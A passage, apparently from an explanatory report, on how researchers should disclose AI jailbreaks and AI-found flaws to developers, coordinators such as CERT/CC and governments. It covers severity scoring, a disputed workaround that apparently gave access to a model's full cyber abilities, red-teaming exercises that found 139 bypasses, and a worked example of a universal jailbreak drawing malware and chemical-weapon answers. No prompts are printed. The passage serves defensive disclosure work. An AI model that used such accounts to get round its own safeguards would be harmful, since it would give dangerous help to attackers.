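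- **Ease of weaponization** is higher the less effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs once they know the technique.
- **Discoverability** gets the full score if the technique is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be.

Reviewers might raise the resulting level if the developer does not expect to have a fix soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unresolved finding.

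Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a bug in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find the bug in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. If a model finds it today, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner detects it. This approach is sensible, but it has the awkward result that a jailbreak's severity rating can fall just because rival models have become more dangerous.

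The latest published version comes from the Frontier Model Forum. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software vulnerabilities. The proposed system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

The Amazon finding scores very differently under Anthropic's July draft depending on whose account is correct. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the government's version, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. The scores below are estimates based on public evidence.

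| Criterion | On Anthropic's evidence | On the government's stated concern |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same exploit | 4, because Mythos 5 can outperform most human experts |
| Breadth | Low, because it found several vulnerabilities but did only one kind of routine task | High, because the full abilities would help with many kinds of attack |
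| Ease of weaponization | Fairly low, because the researchers needed several manual steps | Unknown, because officials have published nothing about the effort involved |
| Discoverability | Zero while Amazon kept it confidential, but high if the requests were as ordinary as Moussouris says | High, if six companies found it within days |
| Likely level | 0 (informational) | 3 (high) or 4 (critical) |

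The two accounts disagree about capability gain, and on Anthropic's evidence the other three criteria do not apply. Oddly, the defence of Anthropic raises one of those three, because if the requests were ordinary ones that any programmer might make, attackers could easily have found them too.

Anthropic's retests show that what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5 wasn't special. The government feared what the same technique would have produced on harder tasks, which the retests don't show by themselves. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Trying it on tasks that only Mythos can do would check this directly, but Anthropic reports CAISI's general opinion of the safeguards and not the result of such a test.

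Anthropic also has an interest in a scale on which this jailbreak scores zero. Still, the criterion is good, and a finder can apply it before involving anyone else. Running the same request on two or three weaker models takes an afternoon. Including the results in the first report answers the question that Anthropic and the government were still arguing about two weeks later.

### Weaknesses that no company can patch

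The second case involves flaws found by AI rather than flaws in AI. While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explain that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

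The argument for telling a government first because it has the power to act is strongest here. A developer can fix a classifier by retraining it, but a weakness in the mathematics can't be patched, so the organisations that rely on the affected methods have to switch to different ones. No single company can make them do that. The US government already had replacements to recommend, because NIST's post-quantum standards, which it designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. On 2 December the NSA called on organisations to speed up the switch immediately. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies backed the call. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

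The government handled the announcement less well. In one notice on 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a second notice that day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

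The confusion was worse because Anthropic had announced two days earlier that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical, and the companies later explained that it was unrelated to the weaknesses behind the NSA's warning. But few people could have told the two apart that week. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. By 5 December an anonymous US official was assuring people they didn't need to hoard food.

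The companies and the administration issued coordinated statements that day, which calmed some of this but came three days late. A finder who involves a government in something this big should ask it to agree on a single public statement before anyone speaks publicly, much as a tester with several affected clients should ask them to agree on one.

A government that learns of weaknesses like these could also ask the finders to pause their research, not just keep quiet about it. There would be a reasonable argument for this, because every new result is another secret to protect while most of the world still uses the old methods.

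Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but they argue against slowing down. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and note that labs in other countries are also doing research. Companies of this size could probably decline a request to pause, but a lone researcher would find it much harder and should get legal advice before agreeing to stop work or stay silent indefinitely.

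### Whether officials keep the finding private

The government published no technical details in either case. Most public information about Amazon's method comes from Moussouris and Anthropic, and neither the companies nor the government has named an affected cryptographic algorithm.

Officials couldn't act without revealing that there was something to find. The export controls made it public that somebody had got past Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release. The NSA's notice showed every hostile intelligence service that AI had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Even limited details can help others find the same thing, as OpenAI has warned about software flaws.

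The warning about cryptography was probably worth that risk, because people can't move to safer methods without being told to. The benefit of a warning is harder to see for a jailbreak that the developer could have blocked quietly. A finder should assume that the public will learn that the finding exists on the day a government acts on it, even if the technique stays secret, and should ask the developer to be ready by then.

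### Whether a government keeps the flaw for itself

Intelligence agencies use secret vulnerabilities to break into their targets' systems, so a government that learns of one has a reason to leave it unfixed. In the United States, officials weigh this in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017.

Under the charter, an agency that has a new vulnerability that is not publicly known submits it to a board drawn from departments across the government. The board weighs how many people depend on the product and how badly an attacker could hurt them against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. It also considers the effects on American companies and relations with other countries. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason to keep the flaw secret. Anthropic quotes the government's position that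 in most cases "responsibly disclosing a newly discovered vulnerability is clearly in the national interest".

The arrangement has three weaknesses. The NSA, which both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, provides the secretariat. Agreements with outside partners can limit what the government discloses. Individual decisions are usually secret, so the public can't check how often the government follows its preference for disclosure.

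Keeping a flaw secret can also cause serious harm. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England, used a stolen NSA exploit for Microsoft Windows. The NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed the patch.

For most AI flaws, the finder can guard against a government keeping the flaw for its own use by also giving the full report to the developer, who can then fix it. An American agency also has less reason to want a secret jailbreak of an American model, since it can ask the developer for a version with fewer safeguards. It might value a jailbreak of a Chinese model much more. The equities process may not cover jailbreaks at all, since it was designed for weaknesses in the security of information systems.

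The cryptographic weaknesses are harder to protect in this way because there is no developer to tell. Moving the world's systems to new methods takes years, and in the meantime an agency that understands the weaknesses might be able to use them. A finder therefore has the least protection against official secrecy in the cases where a government's help is most valuable.

The US government urged everyone to abandon the affected methods, which is some evidence that it put defence first here. An agency that mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have had little reason to give that advice. But the government could still have used the weaknesses in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long officials knew before they warned anyone.

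### What the federal clearinghouse is for

Since July 2026, companies have had a new place to send vulnerabilities to the US government. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The Treasury leads it in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, and companies take part voluntarily.

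The order gives the clearinghouse three jobs. It coordinates scanning for software vulnerabilities, so that organisations don't unknowingly search the same code. It discovers vulnerabilities and checks that they are real. Then it decides which repairs are most urgent and helps distribute the patches. This addresses the problem, clear from Anthropic's bug reports, that AI can now find vulnerabilities much faster than maintainers can fix them.

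The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities from across industries. Open-source software groups are also taking part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Anthropic has promised to join. Moussouris has questioned whether Gold Eagle will fix the gaps in process that recent incidents exposed.

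It is probably the wrong place to report a jailbreak. The order covers vulnerabilities in software, including those that AI finds, but doesn't mention the safeguards of AI models. It also sets out no way for an individual to submit a report. The NSA has a consulting role, and the order doesn't prohibit agencies from using a vulnerability before the software's maker has patched it. A company should ask about this before handing over an important bug, and should report the bug directly to the software's maintainer in any case.

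CNAS proposes a separate process for jailbreaks. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce the attack, try it on other companies' models, and judge its severity before the government chose a response. Possible responses would range from a patch, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to ending public access. A process like this would have been useful in June, when the government imposed an export ban at most three days after a disputed report.

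CNAS's criteria overlap with Anthropic's but add whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks by AI agents. This is useful because an agent can carry out an attack that a chatbot can only describe.

CNAS would also have the process "authorize public disclosure" in a way that minimises security risk. This step needs more care than the proposal gives it. If the government only advised on which details to withhold, finders would gain a competent second opinion. If finders needed its permission to publish, the government could suppress a finding that embarrassed it or a favoured company, and finders would lose the threat of publication, which is normally their only means of pressure.

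### The red-teaming report that NIST withheld

The US government has held back findings about AI flaws before. In October 2024, NIST and the AI safety company Humane Intelligence ran a two-day exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in which about 40 AI researchers attacked AI systems. The targets included Meta's open-weight model Llama, a tool that generates video avatars, and a product meant to protect other AI systems. Representatives of the companies attended.

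The participants found 139 new ways to bypass the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Some methods led systems to disclose personal data or give guidance on cyberattacks. The exercise also tested NIST's own framework for AI risks, and participants reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use.

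NIST completed a report but didn't publish it. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been very difficult even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the explanation comes from mostly unnamed sources. One participant suspected the reason was hostility to work on diversity. Another theory was that the government had shifted its focus to weapons of mass destruction.

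The report was still unpublished when The Decoder wrote about it in 2025. Anyone relying on the case today would need to ask NIST whether that has changed. Even if the report were published now, its findings would concern models that people have largely stopped using.

Withholding these findings differs from an embargo on a dangerous jailbreak because NIST could have removed the working prompts and still published how many attacks succeeded, against which kinds of safeguard, and where its framework had failed. Without a published report, the companies that took part could learn from the exercise but their customers couldn't. The Trump administration reportedly made officials nervous about releasing the findings, but its own AI plan in July 2025 called for more testing of this kind, so the findings would have been useful to it.

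Researchers who join a government exercise should settle beforehand who may publish if the agency doesn't. A written right to release their own findings after a fixed period, without the dangerous details, would be enough. The agency gives up little by granting this right if it intends to publish anyway.

### Choosing the moment

For most jailbreaks, researchers should tell the developer first and may not need to tell a government at all before publishing. If the developer accepts the report and can block the technique, officials have little to add, and the Fable 5 case suggests that involving them could harm the model's users.

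If a jailbreak reliably gives serious help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks, the finder should tell the developer and a national AI institute on the same day, provided the finder's contract allows it. Even a week's delay could matter. The first message to the institute should compare this help with what weaker models provide, since that comparison will matter most in deciding whether a strong response is justified.

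Finders outside the United States have an extra reason to consider which government to tell. The June controls targeted foreign nationals, so a British or Indian researcher who reported a jailbreak to Washington could have lost access to the model, along with everyone around them. AISI cannot withdraw a model, so it is a safer first contact for a finder who fears an overreaction, although it may pass the finding on to the US government.

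The finder should tell a government first when the flaw has no owner who can fix it, as with the cryptographic weaknesses, or when the government's own systems are under attack. OpenAI's late email to Australia shows why the finder shouldn't wait in the second case. The finder should still state a publication date in the first message and offer to discuss it. Officials may have good reasons to ask for more time, but they should have to give those reasons and a new date.

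## How a researcher without an institution can report a finding

A researcher working alone can send a developer the same report as a university or testing company, but an institution also has lawyers, contacts at the developers, a recognised name, secure storage for dangerous material, and staff who can chase replies during working hours. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that just filling in the forms to warn a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more.

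### How much an institution helps

When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, he got only an automated reply. Developers listen to Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for many of them, but they don't promise to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to go to personal contacts on the relevant teams to get attention for a finding, which most researchers can't do.

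On this evidence, belonging to an institution gets a researcher heard but doesn't get the flaw fixed. The comparison is rough, though. Barton-Cooper worked for an AI safety organisation, so he wasn't a complete outsider. He was also writing to one company, xAI, which may not have answered anyone, while Gleave describes several companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may also have a legal reason to stay silent. Legal scholars have warned that a company's written record of a risk could later help someone sue it for negligence. Nothing shows that this is why xAI didn't reply, and a shortage of staff to answer reports would look the same from outside. But ignoring a dated report could also hurt a company in court, so a researcher should keep proof of sending it.

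A researcher without an institution can ask an established organization to help report a finding. David Kuszmar found a jailbreak in ChatGPT and contacted OpenAI, which referred him to Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts its bug bounty. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, several US authorities, including the FBI, showed no interest, and another attempt to reach OpenAI, with help from the news site BleepingComputer, also failed. Kuszmar then went to CERT/CC, which got through to OpenAI.

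CERT/CC reproduced the jailbreak. According to its note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), it notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. The note also reports that OpenAI had mitigated the problem. CERT/CC gave Kuszmar a contact and some credibility, which he had been missing, but it couldn't give him legal protection.

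### FLARE-AI

Kuszmar had to try one organisation after another. FLARE-AI, a free online tool, is meant to let a researcher write one report and send it to everyone who needs it. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, coordinators and people who find flaws.

Only 3 of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous: Anthropic's HackerOne form, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight had some way of coordinating with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page to 53 at MITRE. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to. The people who handle reports consider this critical for deciding what to deal with first, so a researcher should state it in every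 report, even if the form has no field for it.

The survey's count of organisations that allow anonymous reports depends on which form it covered for each organisation. It counts CISA as not allowing them because it covered CISA's form for security incidents. But CISA did accept anonymous reports of vulnerabilities under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, while warning that anonymity limits how far a reporter can take part in discussing the case.

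People who find flaws told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted short forms, and people who receive reports wanted detailed ones. FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both by showing only the questions that apply. Its workflow has eight steps, which come down to this:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intent use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic? A yes to the question about abuse material stops the ordinary process.
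2. The reporter fills in six required fields, which cover the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, what happened, its impact and the date. Contact details are optional. Someone with more to say can fill in up to 30 fields, and questions about attackers appear only if an attacker could use the flaw.
3. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. The file labels each piece of information, so a database can pick out the model's name or the planned publication date without a person retyping it.
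4. The reporter downloads the file and can stop there, since by default FLARE-AI keeps no copy. Otherwise the reporter chooses recipients from a list of developers, coordinators and incident databases. The tool preselects some of them according to the models and harms in the report.

When FLARE-AI opened to the public on 1 July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, according to Zhu and colleagues. Choosing a developer from the list might only add its name to the downloaded report. Until FLARE-AI delivers reports more widely, a researcher should use it to write the report and then send the report to each developer directly.

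FLARE-AI doesn't format reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office. A complaint to a regulator needs different content because the researcher has to explain which law the developer may have broken.

It isn't known whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Security researchers tried early versions by filing flaws they had already found, and their comments improved the wording and layout. But they had agreed to take part, so the sessions couldn't show whether the tool would lead people to report flaws they otherwise wouldn't have. Longpre and colleagues left that question for later work. Five months after the launch, there seem to be no public figures on how many reports people have sent through the tool or what happened to them.

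Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, thinks the tool could be useful, but that projects like it can attract a large number of reports, many of them not serious, and need the backing of authoritative organisations (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*). A large number of reports would hurt lone researchers most, because the people receiving them don't know who these researchers are.

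A bill in Congress could supply some of the authority. According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, it would direct NIST, in consultation with CISA, to set up a voluntary programme and a national database for AI flaws. Outsiders might not be able to use the programme, which the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross describes in *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security* as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models.

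### What CERT/CC does with an AI report

For now, CERT/CC is the best-established coordinator for an outsider reporting an AI flaw. Its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* has fields for the product and version, a technical description, the conditions an attacker would need, and any tools the finder used. Reporters can use a pseudonym. CERT/CC passes their contact details to the companies concerned unless they ask it not to, and the form includes a box for comments that CERT/CC will keep private. CERT/CC includes the product's name in an acknowledgement email, so that field should contain nothing sensitive.

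An account is worth creating because a reporter without one gets no updates and can't talk to the companies through VINCE, CERT/CC's system. In an older set of answers, CERT/CC tells reporters to expect a response within three days.

Staff from CERT/CC and from an AI security team at the same institute then review the report. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the staff arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build products on the models, if they think it is warranted. They can check whether other products share the weakness, which most individuals could not do. They can also add the flaw to CVE, the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities, and publish a note about it. Reports from FLARE-AI can reach them through VINCE.

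CERT/CC has already handled a case involving many developers. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight companies' services as affected by one jailbreak and seven by the other. Kuszmar reported one jailbreak and Jacob Liddle reported the other. CERT/CC notified most of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April 2025, which gave most of the companies 50 days' notice but X only 17.

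The note reports that various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. But of the seven companies listed in its record, only DeepSeek had supplied a statement, which described the problem as a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw.

The 2025 note also outlined how both jailbreaks worked. Publishing this may have seemed a small risk because CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low severity on their own. A researcher with a more dangerous technique should bring up the wording of any public note in the first report to CERT/CC.

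In the United States, anyone who wants CISA itself to act has had to report through its new platform, VINCE-NT, since 17 November 2026. CERT/CC still takes reports through the old platform, and its AI team makes it the better choice for a jailbreak. If a developer objects to a coordinator's involvement, the researcher can point to guidance that CISA, the NSA and foreign partners published in July. The guidance recommends that software makers and online services use coordinators to supplement or replace their own programmes, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026).

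### The proposed clearinghouse

Some researchers want a coordinator just for AI. In March 2025 Longpre and Appel proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route standard flaw reports to everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have since proposed a clearinghouse for jailbreaks with a wider job:

- It would take reports all year from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are.
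- It would grade each jailbreak on a standard scale that all the leading developers had helped to write, and ask specialists to check whether the model's dangerous answers were any good.
- It would notify the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under one embargo, and help developers share fixes.
- When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish with credit and pay a bounty from the developers' money. It would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

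CERT/CC already takes reports, notifies companies and publishes findings. Specialists would be the most useful addition for a lone researcher, who usually can't tell whether a model's instructions for making a weapon would work and shouldn't try them.

The proposal has weak points. Identity checks make sense for an organisation that handles weapons-related material, but they would deter people who need anonymity. Developers would pay the bounties and help write the grading scale, so the clearinghouse would need rules to stop them from influencing individual grades. A collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, a risk that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge for any central store of flaws. Like CERT/CC, the clearinghouse couldn't force a company to fix anything, but it could publicise a company's failure to do so, which SpaceXAI might find harder to ignore than an email.

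### A jailbreak that works on three developers' models

Suppose an independent researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from three developers. Developer A takes jailbreak reports by email, Developer B takes them only through a private bounty with an NDA, and Developer C gives an email address that sends automated replies. The models answered a request for malware and a question about a chemical weapon, but the researcher can't judge whether the answer about the weapon was correct.

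No written procedure exists for researchers without an institution, but companies that test AI security have written rules for their own staff. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks developers to acknowledge a report within 7 days. After at least three attempts to reach a developer, by more than one method and over at least 30 days, Mindgard may bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* treats a software company as unresponsive after 15 days of silence and commits HiddenLayer to publishing the details after 45. These rules bind only the companies that wrote them, but a researcher can cite them to show that a deadline is normal practice.

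| Day | What the researcher does | Written policy or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records the finding, stops testing and removes dangerous material | Judgement, though developers told Longpre and colleagues which details they need |
| 1 | Sends the report to A, B and C, with day 60 as the publication date | Policy for the date (Transluce); judgement for telling all three at once |
| 1 | Asks a national AI institute whether it will accept a report | Judgement |
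| 8 | Writes again, by another route, to any developer that hasn't replied | Policy for the 7 days (Mindgard) |
| 15 | Reports to CERT/CC if any developer is still silent | Policy for the 15 days (HiddenLayer); judgement for going to a coordinator then |
| 50 | Asks each developer about its fix and sends it the draft for factual corrections | Judgement |
| 60 | Publishes, leaving out the technique | Policy for withholding dangerous details (Transluce); judgement for how much to withhold |

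**What to record.** For each model, the researcher should record the name and version, the date and time, the country, and whether they used a website, a programming interface or another company's app. The notes should include the exact prompts and how often they worked, such as 14 times in 20 attempts. They should also include any session identifier the service shows, because the developer can use it to find the conversation in its logs. The researcher should keep these records outside the chatbot account, because the developer may close the account for a breach of its terms.

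The model's full answers are the most dangerous part of the evidence and the least necessary, especially if the developer can retrieve them. A screenshot with the instructions blacked out, like those Barton-Cooper sent to xAI, is enough to show that the safeguards failed. The researcher should keep one encrypted copy of the prompts and delete the harmful output. They shouldn't put the output in a shared folder or paste it into another chatbot to check its accuracy. There is also no good reason to try the jailbreak on more models, since CERT/CC can look for other affected products.

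The researcher should send each developer the prompts, the results for its own model and the publication date, and mention that the other two have the same report. If there is no secure form, the researcher can email the prompts to an official address, because waiting for a form could delay the report by weeks. The harmful answers should not be emailed. The subject line should state that the report concerns a universal jailbreak affecting several developers, because OpenAI's vaguely worded email to Australia got only a routine check.

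Developer B will probably reply with a link to its bounty, much as OpenAI referred Kuszmar to Bugcrowd. The researcher shouldn't sign B's NDA until B confirms in writing that the NDA allows reports to A, C and a government. The researcher can decline the bounty and still send B the report, though that may mean giving up the money, a real loss for someone without a salary.

**When a developer doesn't answer.** A developer's published response time may not apply to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy*, for example, sets a target of acknowledging vulnerability reports within three business days, but it excludes jailbreaks and directs people to unnamed "dedicated channels". No reply by day 4 is therefore weak evidence that the developer is ignoring the report. If there is still no reply on day 8, the researcher should try a different address or form, and ask anyone they know in AI safety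 for an introduction.

If a jailbreak may help with weapons and the finder has no contacts, Mindgard's 30 days is too long to wait before going to a coordinator. Day 15 is also more practical because CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the initial report, so if it counts from day 15, its deadline falls on day 60 as well. The researcher should confirm the date with CERT/CC, since two different publication dates would confuse the developers and give the slowest one an excuse to delay. If an expert or the institute confirms that the weapons answers are accurate, the researcher should go to CERT/CC the same day and agree on a new publication date if necessary.

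CERT/CC may also turn the report down. The researcher could then try CISA through VINCE-NT, or ask a journalist to find out why the developer hasn't replied. The journalist would need the dates and the developer's name, but not the prompts.

**When to involve a government.** The researcher should send the institute the full report as soon as it provides a secure way to do so, because the institute may be able to judge whether the answer about the weapon was any good, which the researcher can't do. If the institute doesn't reply, the researcher should continue with the other steps as planned. A regulator is worth approaching later if C's two months of silence break a published promise to respond to safeguard failures.

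**What to publish.** If by day 60 A has fixed the jailbreak, B has fixed it after hearing from CERT/CC, and C has never replied, the researcher should publish the names of the three models, the dates of each message, how often the jailbreak worked and what each developer did. The post should state that C has not confirmed a fix. Retesting C's model would strengthen that statement but break C's terms again, so the researcher may prefer to leave the retest to CERT/CC.

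The prompts and the idea behind them should stay private while C's model may still be vulnerable. This lets C delay the full account by not replying, which is unfair to the researcher, but publishing it would mainly harm other people. Before the post goes up, someone with relevant expertise should check it for hints about the technique that the researcher has stopped noticing. CERT/CC credits reporters unless they ask it not to, so a researcher without an institution gets a public record of the work even if the technique is never published.

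### When the evidence itself is illegal

None of this applies to child sexual abuse material. Possessing or sending such images can be a crime even if they are evidence of a flaw or were made by an AI model. Longpre and colleagues call these strict-liability cases, meaning that good intentions may be no defence. Models that generate images and video are particularly prone to the problem. Of the 12 reporting systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database included guidance on such material in its form, though Google's programme directs researchers to a separate route for illegal content.

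Researchers should never try to make a model produce this material, however useful the test might seem. If it appears unexpectedly, they should stop at once. They shouldn't take a screenshot, download the image, repeat the prompt to see how often it works, or forward anything to the developer or a colleague. They can write down the date, the model and any session identifier, in words only.

The report should go to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain. The researcher should follow its instructions on what to send and send nothing before reading them. Anyone whose computer has already saved an image should speak to a lawyer before copying, sending or deleting it.

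FLARE-AI blocks these reports and directs people to the authorities. Child safety experts had recommended also letting the reporter file a version without sensitive material, so that the flaw would still appear in the system. Some wanted that version to have no free-text boxes, because even a detailed description could count as distributing illegal content. A researcher who wants to warn the developer should therefore first ask the specialist body or a lawyer what the message may contain. A safe message would probably name the model, give the time and session identifier, and state that the researcher has reported the matter.
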